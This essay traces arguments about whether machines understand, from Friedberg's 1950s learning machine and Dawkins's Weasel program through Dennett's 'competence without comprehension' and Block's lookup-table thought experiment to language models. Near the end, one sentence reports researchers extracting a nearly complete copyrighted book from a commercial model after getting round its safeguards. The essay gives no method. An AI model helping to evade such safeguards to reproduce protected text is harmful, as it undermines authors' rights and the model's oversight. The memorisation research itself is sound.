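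Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student who spent the summer of 1957 at IBM, tried a version of random generation with selection. His learning machine wrote programs of 64 instructions for a very simple computer, which he simulated on an IBM 704. One task was to combine two stored bits into their AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and to put the result in a given location. The machine generated a program at random and ran it. The only feedback was whether the program had succeeded or failed, and the machine used this to score individual instructions. For each location in the program, it came to favour the instruction most often present in successful runs.

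Friedberg was trying to get feedback on individual instructions from a problem that didn't provide it. If each of the 64 instructions had been right or wrong regardless of the others, the successes would gradually have shown which were right. The machine did learn to solve some extremely simple problems, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times as long as expected from pure chance. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quotes Friedberg as saying that the machine had succeeded, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was about as close to his ultimate goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

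A learner can do worse than a guesser partly because of the mesa phenomenon, which Friedberg and his colleagues themselves discussed. Their machine changed one instruction at a time, so after a failure it usually tried a nearly identical program, which was likely to fail for the same reason. A blind guesser starts afresh each time. The machine's many attempts were far from independent and, like the zoo macaques' pages of the letter S, included little that was new.

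Minsky's other explanation was that the machine credited the wrong things. An instruction that fetches the first bit is useful only if a later instruction uses that bit, and in a different program the same instruction, in the same place, may overwrite something important. Credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that perform a function together, and scoring the instructions one by one misses this. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem and saw it in any complex task. If a player wins a chess game after a million internal decisions, giving each a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are largely independent.

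In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) modified the system and reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared machines that scored instructions with similar machines that did not, and found that scoring could help. Minsky notes that the system was by then only a little worse than chance. He argued that the changes had merely brought the machine closer to blind guessing by making it take larger and more random steps, and that its results should be better than chance before anyone concludes that it learned anything. Both claims can be true, because the machine with scoring may have done better than a similar one without it while both did worse than blind guessing.

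The same paper reports a clearer success with a method that split a problem into parts and handled them in order of difficulty. Minsky observes that this method used no reinforcement. Like the Logic Theorist's list of subproblems, it replaced one large search with several small ones, each with its own test of success. Newell, whom Minsky quotes with approval, doubted that a win, loss or draw alone contained enough information for a chess program to learn from in a reasonable time. This eventually proved too pessimistic. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the results of games against itself, although it took tens of millions of games and had a much better way of dividing credit among its moves.

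### Whether heuristics amount to understanding

In 1958 Simon and Newell publicly concluded from their program that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to apply such terms to machines without carefully explaining them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon and Newell's reply that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

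Psychologists had long contrasted trial and error with insight, a grasp of a problem's structure. In their psychological paper of the same year, Newell and colleagues argued that this contrast was confused. In their view, every solver must try possibilities in some order, openly or in the head, and solvers differ in whether that order depends on the problem. The British Museum algorithm uses the same order for every theorem, while the Logic Theorist's order depends on the theorem's structure, so it can skip most possibilities. For Newell and colleagues, this is what it means to approach a problem meaningfully. Insight is then a matter of degree and can be measured by how much search it saves.

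The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied this in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Shaw had worked on the program. He argued that insight means seeing what is essential in a problem, which comes before any search. In his view, a chess master first notices that one area of the board looks promising and only then counts out the moves there, rather than sifting through thousands of moves with good rules of thumb. Dreyfus thought that the people who chose the heuristics for Newell, Shaw and Simon's programs had already separated the essential from the inessential, so the insight was theirs.

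The Logic Theorist's design lends Dreyfus some support. Its test of similarity counts features that its programmers chose, and Newell and colleagues acknowledge that it uses concepts without forming any. But getting its heuristics from someone else does not show that the program lacked understanding. Newell had studied with George Pólya, a mathematician who worked on heuristics for solving mathematical problems, and we do not usually say that students fail to understand a proof because a teacher taught them to work backward. A better objection is that such students can usually explain why working backward is legitimate and can use it in geometry the next day, whereas the Logic Theorist stored expressions of logic and nothing about why its methods worked. If understanding means grasping why one's methods work, the program lacked it, even if it had insight in Newell and Simon's sense.

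Wang's program causes trouble for that sense too. It needs no trial and error, so if insight is whatever reduces search, the program has more insight than the Logic Theorist, and a routine for long division also has a great deal. Newell and Simon later came close to accepting this in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, where they said that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. They argued that something is a problem because of the search it would take if nobody applied any intelligence to it. This explains why a program that searches very little may still embody a great deal of intelligence, but in this case it seems natural to credit that intelligence to Wang.

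## Dawkins's Weasel program and Dennett's competence without comprehension

The people who wrote the Logic Theorist understood logic, so a critic could always credit its successes to them. Natural selection is a harder case for such a critic because, on the standard account, it produced eyes, wings and brains from copying errors, with no one directing the process. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used the typing monkeys to explain how this could happen. Opponents of evolution often say that an eye is as unlikely to arise by chance as a monkey is to type a line of Shakespeare. Dawkins agreed that chance alone could produce neither, and wrote a short program to show how much selection changes the odds.

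### How the program works

The target is a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including spaces. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar can produce 27^28 strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10^40.

The program starts with a random string of 28 characters and copies it many times, with a small chance of error at each character. It compares the copies with the target and keeps only the closest match. That copy becomes the parent of the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a copy matches the target exactly.

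In the first run Dawkins described, the tenth generation was still gibberish, the thirtieth was "METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL", and the 43rd matched the target phrase. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run lasted about half an hour. Dawkins estimated that the same computer would need about 10^30 years if it guessed the whole string afresh each time.

Each generation contains many copies, so there are more attempts than generations. Dawkins did not say how many copies, but with 100 per generation, 43 generations would make 4,300 attempts, which is still negligible beside 10^40. The copying errors are as random as a monkey's keystrokes. The program needs far fewer attempts because it uses what Dawkins called cumulative selection, in which each attempt starts from the best result so far rather than from nothing, as in single-step selection.

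The three-letter target "HAM" is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose the program starts with XQJ and makes the copies XQM, XRJ and TQJ. Only XQM has a letter in the right place, so the program keeps it. Its copies might be XAM, LQM and XQP. XQP has lost the correct M, but that does no harm because the program keeps XAM. If a copy of XAM then happens to change the X to H, the program reaches HAM.

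These copies were luckier than most. The average wait is easier to calculate for a simpler version that makes one copy at a time, changes one randomly chosen position to a random key, and keeps the copy only if it is better. When all three letters are wrong, a change at any position has a one in 27 chance of being right, so the first improvement takes 27 copies on average. With two letters wrong, the change must also fall on one of those two positions, which raises the average to 40.5 copies. The last letter takes 81. The total is 148.5 copies, compared with 19,683 for guessing all three letters at once. For the full 28 characters, the same calculation gives about 3,000 copies. Adding one more character would multiply the average number of random guesses by 27, but would add only about 130 copies to cumulative selection.

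### The objection that the program already contains the answer

The obvious objection is that the program contained the phrase from the start and could have printed it at once. Picking the phrase out of all strings of its length takes about 133 bits of information, and Dawkins supplied all of it when he typed the phrase in.

Dawkins made much the same point himself. He called the model "misleading in important ways" because it selects from each generation by resemblance to a distant target, whereas evolution has no long-term goal and favours only what survives and reproduces now. The program demonstrates the arithmetic of cumulative selection, as intended, but it cannot show that nature provides a suitable selector.

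William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show evidence of a designer), has turned this objection into a general theory. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) measure how much help a search receives. If blind search succeeds with probability p and the actual search with probability q, the help, or "active information", is log2(q/p) bits. In their example, a lock has five wheels of ten digits each and a thief has time for eight tries, so the thief's chance is 8 in 100,000. If the thief knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain. The chance rises by a factor of 32, so the active information is five bits.

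For the Weasel program, the biologist Joe Felsenstein puts the figure at about 124 bits in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009). He compares about 10^40 blind tries with the 728 that one version of the program needs. Dembski and Marks analyse a version that locks each correct letter in place. Dawkins's description does not mention locking, and a correct letter can be lost in copying. The objection applies to both versions, since each selector needs the target, but the locking version reveals much more on each try. Dembski and Marks note that someone who learns which letters are right can find a phrase of any length in at most 26 tries on a 27-key keyboard, by offering a string of all A's, then all B's, and so on, without needing to test the last key.

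By their formula, making 1,024 blind attempts instead of one adds about ten bits of active information, although the searcher has learned nothing about the target. The measure therefore reflects both knowledge and effort, so we can't infer from it alone that somebody supplied the knowledge.

The theory relies mainly on the "no free lunch" theorem in optimisation. Averaged over every possible way of scoring the points in a search space, all search methods that never repeat a point do equally well, so a method that beats blind search on one problem must do worse on others. Dembski and Marks conclude that a successful search must incorporate information about its problem, and that it is wrong to describe evolutionary algorithms as creating information.

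In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they argue that finding a good search is itself a search, and that it takes at least as much information as the good search provides. A simple version of the argument supposes that the available searches succeed with probability p on average. Then at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. If p is one in a million, at most one search in 500,000 can have an even chance or better. The probability of picking such a search at random is therefore at most p/q, which amounts to at least log2(q/p) bits, the active information of a search that succeeds with probability q. Dembski illustrates the argument with a child who hunts for an Easter egg while someone calls "warmer" or "colder" (Mind Matters, 2025). The calls help, but Dembski asks how the caller knew where the egg was.

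### Smooth landscapes

Biologists and mathematicians have mostly accepted the theorems but denied that they apply to evolution. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2007) examines the assumption that all assignments of scores are equally likely. If biological fitness worked like that, a genome's fitness would be unrelated to the fitness of similar genomes, and changing one letter of DNA would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence. We know this is false, because every child is born with dozens of new mutations and most children are healthy. Cumulative selection needs only that similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, as they do in real organisms.

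Felsenstein suggests that this smoothness comes from ordinary physics. When he moves a pebble in his back yard, the grass, trees and fences do not rearrange themselves, because most things interact only weakly with things far away. On this view, natural selection transfers information from the environment into the genome, and the environment can have that information without anybody putting it there. Felsenstein adds that even if a designer did arrange the smoothness, natural selection would still produce the organisms.

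In 2015 Winston Ewert, who writes with Dembski and Marks, granted that weak long-range interactions should make fitness somewhat smoother than chance would, and so supply some active information. He thereby conceded that active information need not come from a mind, but not that these interactions supply enough of it to produce complex organisms. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) therefore goes too far in treating his statement as a surrender. Felsenstein (2015), in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them*, reports that the two sides also agree on the theorems. They disagree about which collection of searches to average over. The collection includes processes that ignore fitness or favour the unfit, and a process in which fitter organisms leave more offspring is already unusual among them.

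Computer science offers some support for Dembski on a narrower point. The computer scientist Peter Jeavons argues in *Zygon* that evolutionary algorithms generally work only after considerable fine-tuning. Someone has to choose how to represent, vary and score the solutions, and a poor choice can leave the search no better than guessing. The objection is therefore stronger against engineered systems than against biology, because we can name the people who made those choices in an engineered system. But active information isn't the same as understanding. The thief who knows that the digits are even has five bits of active information but may not know how a lock works.

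### Evolution without a target string

Experiments with digital organisms allow a fairer test, because the selection rule doesn't have to contain the solution. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population began with a program of 50 instructions that could copy itself but do nothing else of interest.

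The researchers wanted to know whether the programs would evolve the ability to compute EQU, which compares two strings of bits and returns 1 wherever they agree. The only logical operation in the instruction set is NAND, which returns 0 where both bits are 1 and returns 1 everywhere else. Computing EQU takes at least five correctly connected NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers knew of that did it had 19 instructions. A program that computed EQU received a large bonus of processing time, which let it copy itself faster. Eight simpler functions earned smaller bonuses.

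EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of another 50 populations that were rewarded for EQU alone, although these tried more different programs on average. The generator was the same in both conditions. When only EQU was rewarded, selection had nothing to build on until a program computed the whole function, so the feedback on progress toward EQU was pass/fail. The smaller bonuses made the feedback graded, like the clicks of the faulty safe.

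The first programs to compute EQU usually differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but from the original ancestor by many. No particular simpler function was essential to reaching EQU. Some of the mutations that led to it were harmful when they appeared, and a rule that always kept the best copy, as the Weasel program does, might have eliminated them.

The selector in this experiment checks only what a program computes, not its instructions. EQU is defined by a table with one entry for each of the four pairs of input bits, and that table does not show how to build the function out of NANDs. The populations found working arrangements that nobody had given them. The objection still has some force, because the researchers chose which functions to reward and by how much. Dembski and Marks call such help "stair-step search" and observe that a badly chosen step can be a hindrance.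 In their example of three phrases, each serving as a guide to the next, the last phrase is easier to reach if the middle one is left out. The experiment therefore shows that a blind process can find a way to perform a task when the selector specifies only the task and rewards simpler achievements, but it does not show how often such intermediate rewards occur in nature.

### Dennett's two inversions

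The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that evolution had a lesson for theories of the mind. The title of his paper *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) comes from Robert MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that, if Darwin was right, a flawless machine could come from a maker who had no idea how to build one. MacKenzie thought this was absurd, but Dennett thought it was true and an accurate summary of Darwin's theory.

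Dennett finds the same inversion in the work of Alan Turing. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for scientists and engineers, and many had degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that the work did not require understanding, because a machine that follows simple rules for reading and writing symbols can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

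Dennett's biological examples are behaviours and structures that have good reasons behind them, although no creature has ever thought of those reasons. He calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". The larva of the caddis fly, for example, builds a food sieve that closely resembles a lobster trap. The reasons for the trap's design appear in a patent application, but those for the sieve are not represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process of natural selection. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets all the food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it does not need to know why this works.

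Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" to argue that comprehension comes in degrees, though people often take it to mean that a machine may do anything and still understand nothing. In the 2009 paper he says that we may insist on the phrase for simple devices, but that as their competence grows, the claim that they have no comprehension at all becomes less persuasive. He thinks there are intermediate cases, such as creatures that half understand, for which ordinary language has no good words. Everyone accepts that the other abilities of living things are made from parts that comprehend nothing, such as the proteins that copy and repair DNA. Dennett asks why comprehension should be the only exception.

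Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) uses this idea to explain how human minds arose. In a talk for Big Think, he says that comprehension is an effect of having many competences, and that we have the order backwards when we send children to university expecting comprehension to give them competence. Culture played a large part in the rise of human minds, above all through language, which lets people acquire skills that others developed. Dennett observes that language can carry information along a chain of speakers who do not really understand what they are "parrotting". A recipe or a method of long division can therefore spread before the people learning it know why it works.

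In Dennett's account, human beings eventually became able to represent reasons as well as benefit from them. Natural selection can get stuck on a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse, even when a better design exists. A person who can describe the situation may see that there is a better design and work out how to reach it.

The argument from parts puts the burden of proof on Dennett's opponents but does not settle the matter. A heart is just something that pumps, so an account of how its parts pump leaves nothing out. Philosophers such as John Searle deny that understanding is like this, because they think a full description of what a system does would still leave open whether it understands. Dennett's gradualism, which holds that no sharp boundary separates no comprehension from full comprehension, also does not establish where a particular machine falls. But it does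 make the claim that machines comprehend nothing harder to defend as they come to do more.

### Whether complexity requires greater complexity

In a 1994 paper about ants, Eric Werner, who studies complex systems, stated a principle that seems to contradict Dennett's account: "Complex structures can only be generated by more complex structures." Werner thinks it applies equally well to typing monkeys and to language models, Alexander Nazaryan reports in *Could Monkeys Really Type All of Shakespeare?*, a January 2025 New York Times article about Woodcock and Falletta's work on finite monkeys. Nazaryan infers that without constant curation such models will produce incoherence or "AI slop", and that more powerful systems will need more intensive human oversight.

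One version of the principle is a theorem. If we measure a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it, then a program that runs without random choices or outside input cannot print anything much more complex than itself. The theorem doesn't apply to a monkey at a typewriter, which easily produces strings with no short description because each random keystroke adds new information. It also doesn't apply to an evolving population, which takes in information from its surroundings. Werner might answer that the surroundings help generate the structure, and that the organism and its surroundings together are more complex than the organism alone. That may be true, but then the principle no longer conflicts with Dennett, who never claimed that organisms evolve in isolation.

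The inference about oversight fails for a different reason, which is that whatever judges an output can be much simpler than the output. A proof checker, for example, is a fairly short program that can verify proofs far longer than itself. Dawkins, whom Nazaryan also interviewed, gave the more useful condition for the monkeys to succeed: "If it's cumulative, obviously, you can get somewhere."

### A blind process can have a comprehending product

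Of Dennett's two inversions, Darwin's gives better evidence that competence can arise with no understanding anywhere in its history, because natural selection understands nothing of what it makes. Turing's inversion concerns the thing made rather than its maker. A pocket calculator doesn't understand arithmetic, but the engineers who designed it do.

We cannot tell whether something understands what it does just from the fact that the process that made it understands nothing. Natural selection has no understanding, and it produced both the cuckoo chick, which does not know why it pushes eggs out of the nest, and the biologists who worked out the reason.

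This matters for language models because their training resembles selection in one respect. An automatic procedure makes small changes to the numbers inside the model so that it predicts text better, and the procedure understands neither the text nor the model. This doesn't show that the model can't understand anything, as some people infer, because natural selection understands nothing and yet it produced human beings, who do understand things. Nor does the model's competence show that it must understand, as others infer, because a calculator is competent at arithmetic without understanding it.

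### Applying the phrase to language models

In the 2017 book, before chatbots were common, Dennett discussed machine translation and IBM's question-answering system Watson. He worried less that machines would take over than that people would overestimate how much their new tools comprehend and give the tools authority beyond their competence. This warning was about particular machines and is consistent with his view that a machine could comprehend in principle. In his last interview, with The Spectator, he described consciousness as the result of many streams of content that compete for influence in the brain. The Spectator compares this to the architecture of language models, but the resemblance is loose and does not bear on whether the models comprehend.

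For *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings and asked both him and the model ten philosophical questions. They collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Experts on Dennett's work identified his answer among the five 51% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. The model needed only a few attempts to fool experts often, so a large number of attempts cannot explain its success. But it was trained on his writings, and an answer that sounds like Dennett may repeat something he wrote. The test measured competence at imitation and was not designed to detect comprehension.

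Several philosophers have defended views close to the popular reading of the phrase. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, holds that AI systems can act successfully without intelligence. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, attribute language models' fluency to patterns in human language use. People who understood what they were saying left those patterns in the text, and a model can reproduce them without sharing the understanding. This gives a more plausible answer to Dembski's question about the source of the information, since we know that people wrote the training data. But as with the Logic Theorist's borrowed heuristics, knowing where the competence came from does not settle whether the model understands.

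*The Singleton Fallacy*, a 2021 reply to such critics, argues that they treat understanding as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. It relies on another of Dennett's ideas, the "intentional stance", on which we attribute beliefs and desires to a system when this is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. We explain people's behaviour this way, whereas we explain a chainsaw by its mechanism. On this view, we are justified in attributing understanding to a language model if doing so predicts its answers better than any simpler description.

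The stance can also lead to a more modest verdict. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks which beliefs and desires would best explain a chatbot's behaviour, and proposes that it is playing a game of making suitable conversational moves. It need not want what it says it wants, or believe what it asserts. To play well, it would have to grasp a great deal about which moves are suitable, but it might not grasp why its medical advice works. This would have to be checked subject by subject, for example by changing a case so that the usual advice no longer applies and seeing whether the model's advice changes accordingly.

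## Block's machine that looks up every sensible conversation

A chatbot could adjust its medical advice correctly in every such case because somebody had stored all the answers in advance. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) builds a thought experiment on this possibility. It starts from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

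### The machine and the argument

If the test lasts an hour, a typist can produce only a finite number of different strings of characters. Suppose a very large team lists them all and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always makes sense. To keep the replies convincing, the team might give that party the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

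The generator is a procedure that lists every typable string, and the selector is the team that accepts or rejects each one. The team finishes selecting before the judge begins the test. The result is like Borges's total library with the nonsense removed and a good index added.

Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. His argument can be set out as follows:

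1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any typed input, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. There could be a machine that has the capacity only because it looks up stored conversations.
3. That machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not the same as that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

Block supports the third premise with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the brilliant moves Jones makes are no evidence that he is a brilliant player.

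Block holds that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, although the story suggests the reason is that it echoes its programmers' intelligence. He says in a footnote that a machine produced by a "cosmic accident" would be just as unintelligent. If monkeys happened to type the whole table, there would be no programmers whose intelligence the machine could echo, but it would still only be matching strings.

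This also answers the complaint that, by Block's reasoning, every intelligent machine would owe its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it, just as children do not owe theirs to their parents in the relevant sense. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

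Most philosophers have accepted the third premise, but McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, does not think it is obvious. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing a calculation with a stored list of its results, and in principle they could replace the whole model with a table in this way. Nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that any mental states we would grant to the original program we should also grant to the optimised version. A defender of Block can answer that the thinking took place while the model was working out the entries, and that the table merely records it. McDermott's example shows that a table need not be a list of other people's remarks, but it does not show that looking things up in the table is thinking.

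Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. The machine cannot discuss anything that happened after the team finished its work, but Block answers that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years is still intelligent. The reply would work only if there were a kind of conversation that any intelligent being could manage and the machine could not, and the machine's table contains every sensible conversation that fits into an hour.

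### How large the table would be

The second premise is only that such a machine is possible, and the entropy rate gives a rough estimate of what building one would take. If English carries h bits per character, there are about 2^(hL) typical conversations of L characters. Let h be 1, which is within Shannon's range, and let the two parties together type 260 characters a minute, the speed Kontoyiannis assumed for his monkeys.

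The machine can save space by storing a tree instead of a list. It needs only one good reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's possible remarks multiply the number of entries.

| Length of test | Characters | Entries in the list | Entries in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 260 | 10^78 | 10^39 |
| 5 minutes | 1,300 | 10^391 | 10^196 |
| 1 hour | 15,600 | 10^4,696 | 10^2,348 |

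The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. At one atom per entry, the list would use them all after about one minute of conversation, and the tree after about two. For a five-minute test, the length Turing mentioned in a famous prediction, even the tree would need the atoms of 10^116 universes.

Block considers a different estimate, based on the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1,500 possible conversations. This is about 3,200 orders of magnitude below the figure for the list in the table above, but still impossible to store.

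A judge trying to expose the machine might type gibberish instead of normal English, which would require a much larger tree. A person can respond sensibly to gibberish, if only by asking what it means, so the machine needs entries for it too. A tree covering everything a judge could type on 27 keys would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe after about 56 characters of the judge's typing.

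### What passing the test is evidence of

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses this kind of arithmetic to defend the test. He begins with monkeys at typewriters, which might by luck type plausible answers to all of a judge's questions. A single pass therefore cannot prove that a machine has any general ability, but repeated passes by luck quickly become improbable. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning. If the judges pick k of them at random, the chance that it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of those is below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 tests and one in 10^27 for 1,000. Real judges do not choose questions at random from all the possibilities, so the figures are idealised. But a good record on unpredictable questions is strong evidence that the machine could also have answered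 many others.

Those unasked questions make the table too large to build. Replies to the questions the judges did ask take little room, but the storage needed for replies to even half of those they might have asked grows exponentially with the length of the test. Shieber imagines a memory that fills the universe and holds one bit in each Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across. It would hold fewer than 10^200 bits, enough for a conversation of about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Even if his estimate were too small by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would be only about 4,000 characters.

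A memory the size of the universe is also too large to search during a conversation, because no signal travels faster than light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates that this limit cuts the longest test a table could pass from about 37 seconds to about 27. With a more reasonable storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine one mile in radius could pass a test of 5.6 seconds.

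Any machine we could actually meet that can converse sensibly on any subject for several minutes must therefore work out its replies from something much more compact than a list of them. Dennett made a similar point in 1978, in comments on an early version of Block's paper. He proposed to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly *without* an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his main claim, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also asked whether the machine must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it. The stricter condition might exclude people, who may only postpone it, while the looser one might admit a machine that combines a modest number of stored conversations with some tricks and lasts just long enough to pass.

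Compactness may not be enough for thought either. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It could do this for a decade without needing more equipment, but Block was inclined to say that it calculates physics and does no thinking of its own. According to Shieber, Block has since said that his remarks about such simulations went too far. The simulation is certainly a much less clear case than the table. If a compact program converses well, there is good reason to expect that it represents its subject matter in some way, because that would explain how so small a program gives so many right answers. This is an inference to the best explanation, and nobody has proved how much internal machinery, or what sort, a program needs to hold a conversation.

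One objection to Block's machine is that it is physically impossible. His main answer is that this does not matter, because he is criticising a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim has to hold in every possible case, including those that could not occur in a universe like ours. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the machine's table could fit inside a head. Shieber objects that modern physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, whether or not matter is infinitely divisible. Shieber is probably right about the physics, but this does not affect Block's main answer.

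Shieber grants that Block is right in principle, but Block is asking what intelligence consists in, while Shieber is asking what we may conclude when a real machine passes the Turing test. Similarly, an atom-for-atom copy of a banknote would still be counterfeit, so being genuine cannot be the same as having a certain physical structure. But if no forger can make such a copy, close inspection remains excellent evidence that a note is genuine. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing this way, reading him as making a claim about the actual world rather than offering a definition. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, also thinks Turing's proposal is less behaviourist than scientific, because whatever thinking is, we should be able to detect it through its effects.

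The table is also a problem for the claim that no computer could ever pass the test. Because the table is finite, a computer could in principle run it, so no theorem about what computers can compute will show that they couldn't pass an hour-long test. To argue that computers can't pass in practice, someone would have to show that every program that passes is impossibly large or slow, and nobody has done so.

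### Whether language models resemble the table

Language models have long been able to converse for more than Shieber's 27 seconds. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, the judges mistook it for the human 73% of the time.

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about 1.6 × 10^13 bits if each parameter has 16 bits. By Shieber's formula, a table of that size could cover conversations of up to 44 characters, or about nine words, so a language model is too small to be Block's machine. But it might be something like the smaller machine with some stored conversations and a bag of tricks. Block took his example of such tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which picked out words such as "father"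 and turned the user's own sentences into questions. Whether a language model resembles this smaller machine depends on how much of what it writes comes from stored text and how general its other methods are.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal addressed this with a counting argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They treat each piece of text as drawing on a few skills, such as using a metaphor, following a syllogism or knowing some everyday physics, picked at random from a long list. They also rely on the "scaling laws", the observed pattern that a model's errors in predicting new text shrink predictably as the model and its training data grow. If the skills are mixed at random, a model that makes few errors overall cannot be bad at very many skills or combinations of skills, because its errors would then show up in too many texts. They derive that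 when a model grows about tenfold, it becomes roughly as good at combining 2k skills as the smaller model was at combining k.

Combinations of skills quickly outnumber the texts that could illustrate them. For example, 1,000 skills can be combined five at a time in about 8 × 10^12 ways. A training set of 10^13 tokens contains about 10^11 passages of 100 tokens, so if each passage uses five skills, the training set can illustrate at most a little over 1% of the combinations. A model that can handle a tenth of the combinations must therefore handle most of that tenth without having seen an example.

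This conclusion assumes that the model can handle so many combinations, which the theory derives from an idealised picture of text. *Skill-Mix* (2023), by Dingli Yu, Arora, Goyal and colleagues, tested this directly. The researchers chose several skills at random from a list of about a hundred, along with one of about a hundred topics, and asked a model for a short text on that topic that used all the skills. With five skills there are more than seven billion such requests. In one case GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that combined a metaphor, a statistical syllogism, some elementary physics and a self-serving excuse for any defeat. It did well enough with five skills for the researchers to conclude that it was probably combining them in ways it had not seen in training. In a 2024 follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, smaller models trained on texts that combined two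 or three skills also got better at combining four or five.

These results count against the idea that the model retrieves whole passages, as Block's machine does, but they count less against looser kinds of imitation. The prompt names the skills, so the model does not have to work out which skills a problem needs. Language models also did most of the grading, with spot checks by people. A model could pass by learning a flexible template for each skill and a way to combine the templates. This would not be a lookup table, but whether it would amount to understanding metaphor or physics is a separate question.

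### Memorised text

Language models also memorise some of their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of its training data word for word when given the openings of passages. Models reproduced more when they were larger, when a passage had occurred many times in training, or when the prompt was longer. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, although it had not memorised most of the books they tested. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting nearly all of the same book from a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting round its safeguards. A model that recites such a passage is doing what Block's machine does, and the credit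 for the passage belongs to its author.

There is a limit to how much a model can memorize. John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, for *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is that size, on about 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 60 trillion characters. If each character carries one bit of information, the model has room for about a two-thousandth of the information in that text. It can store some famous books, but it has to find regularities to predict the rest as well as it does. Shieber's argument about the universe therefore applies to real models on a smaller scale.

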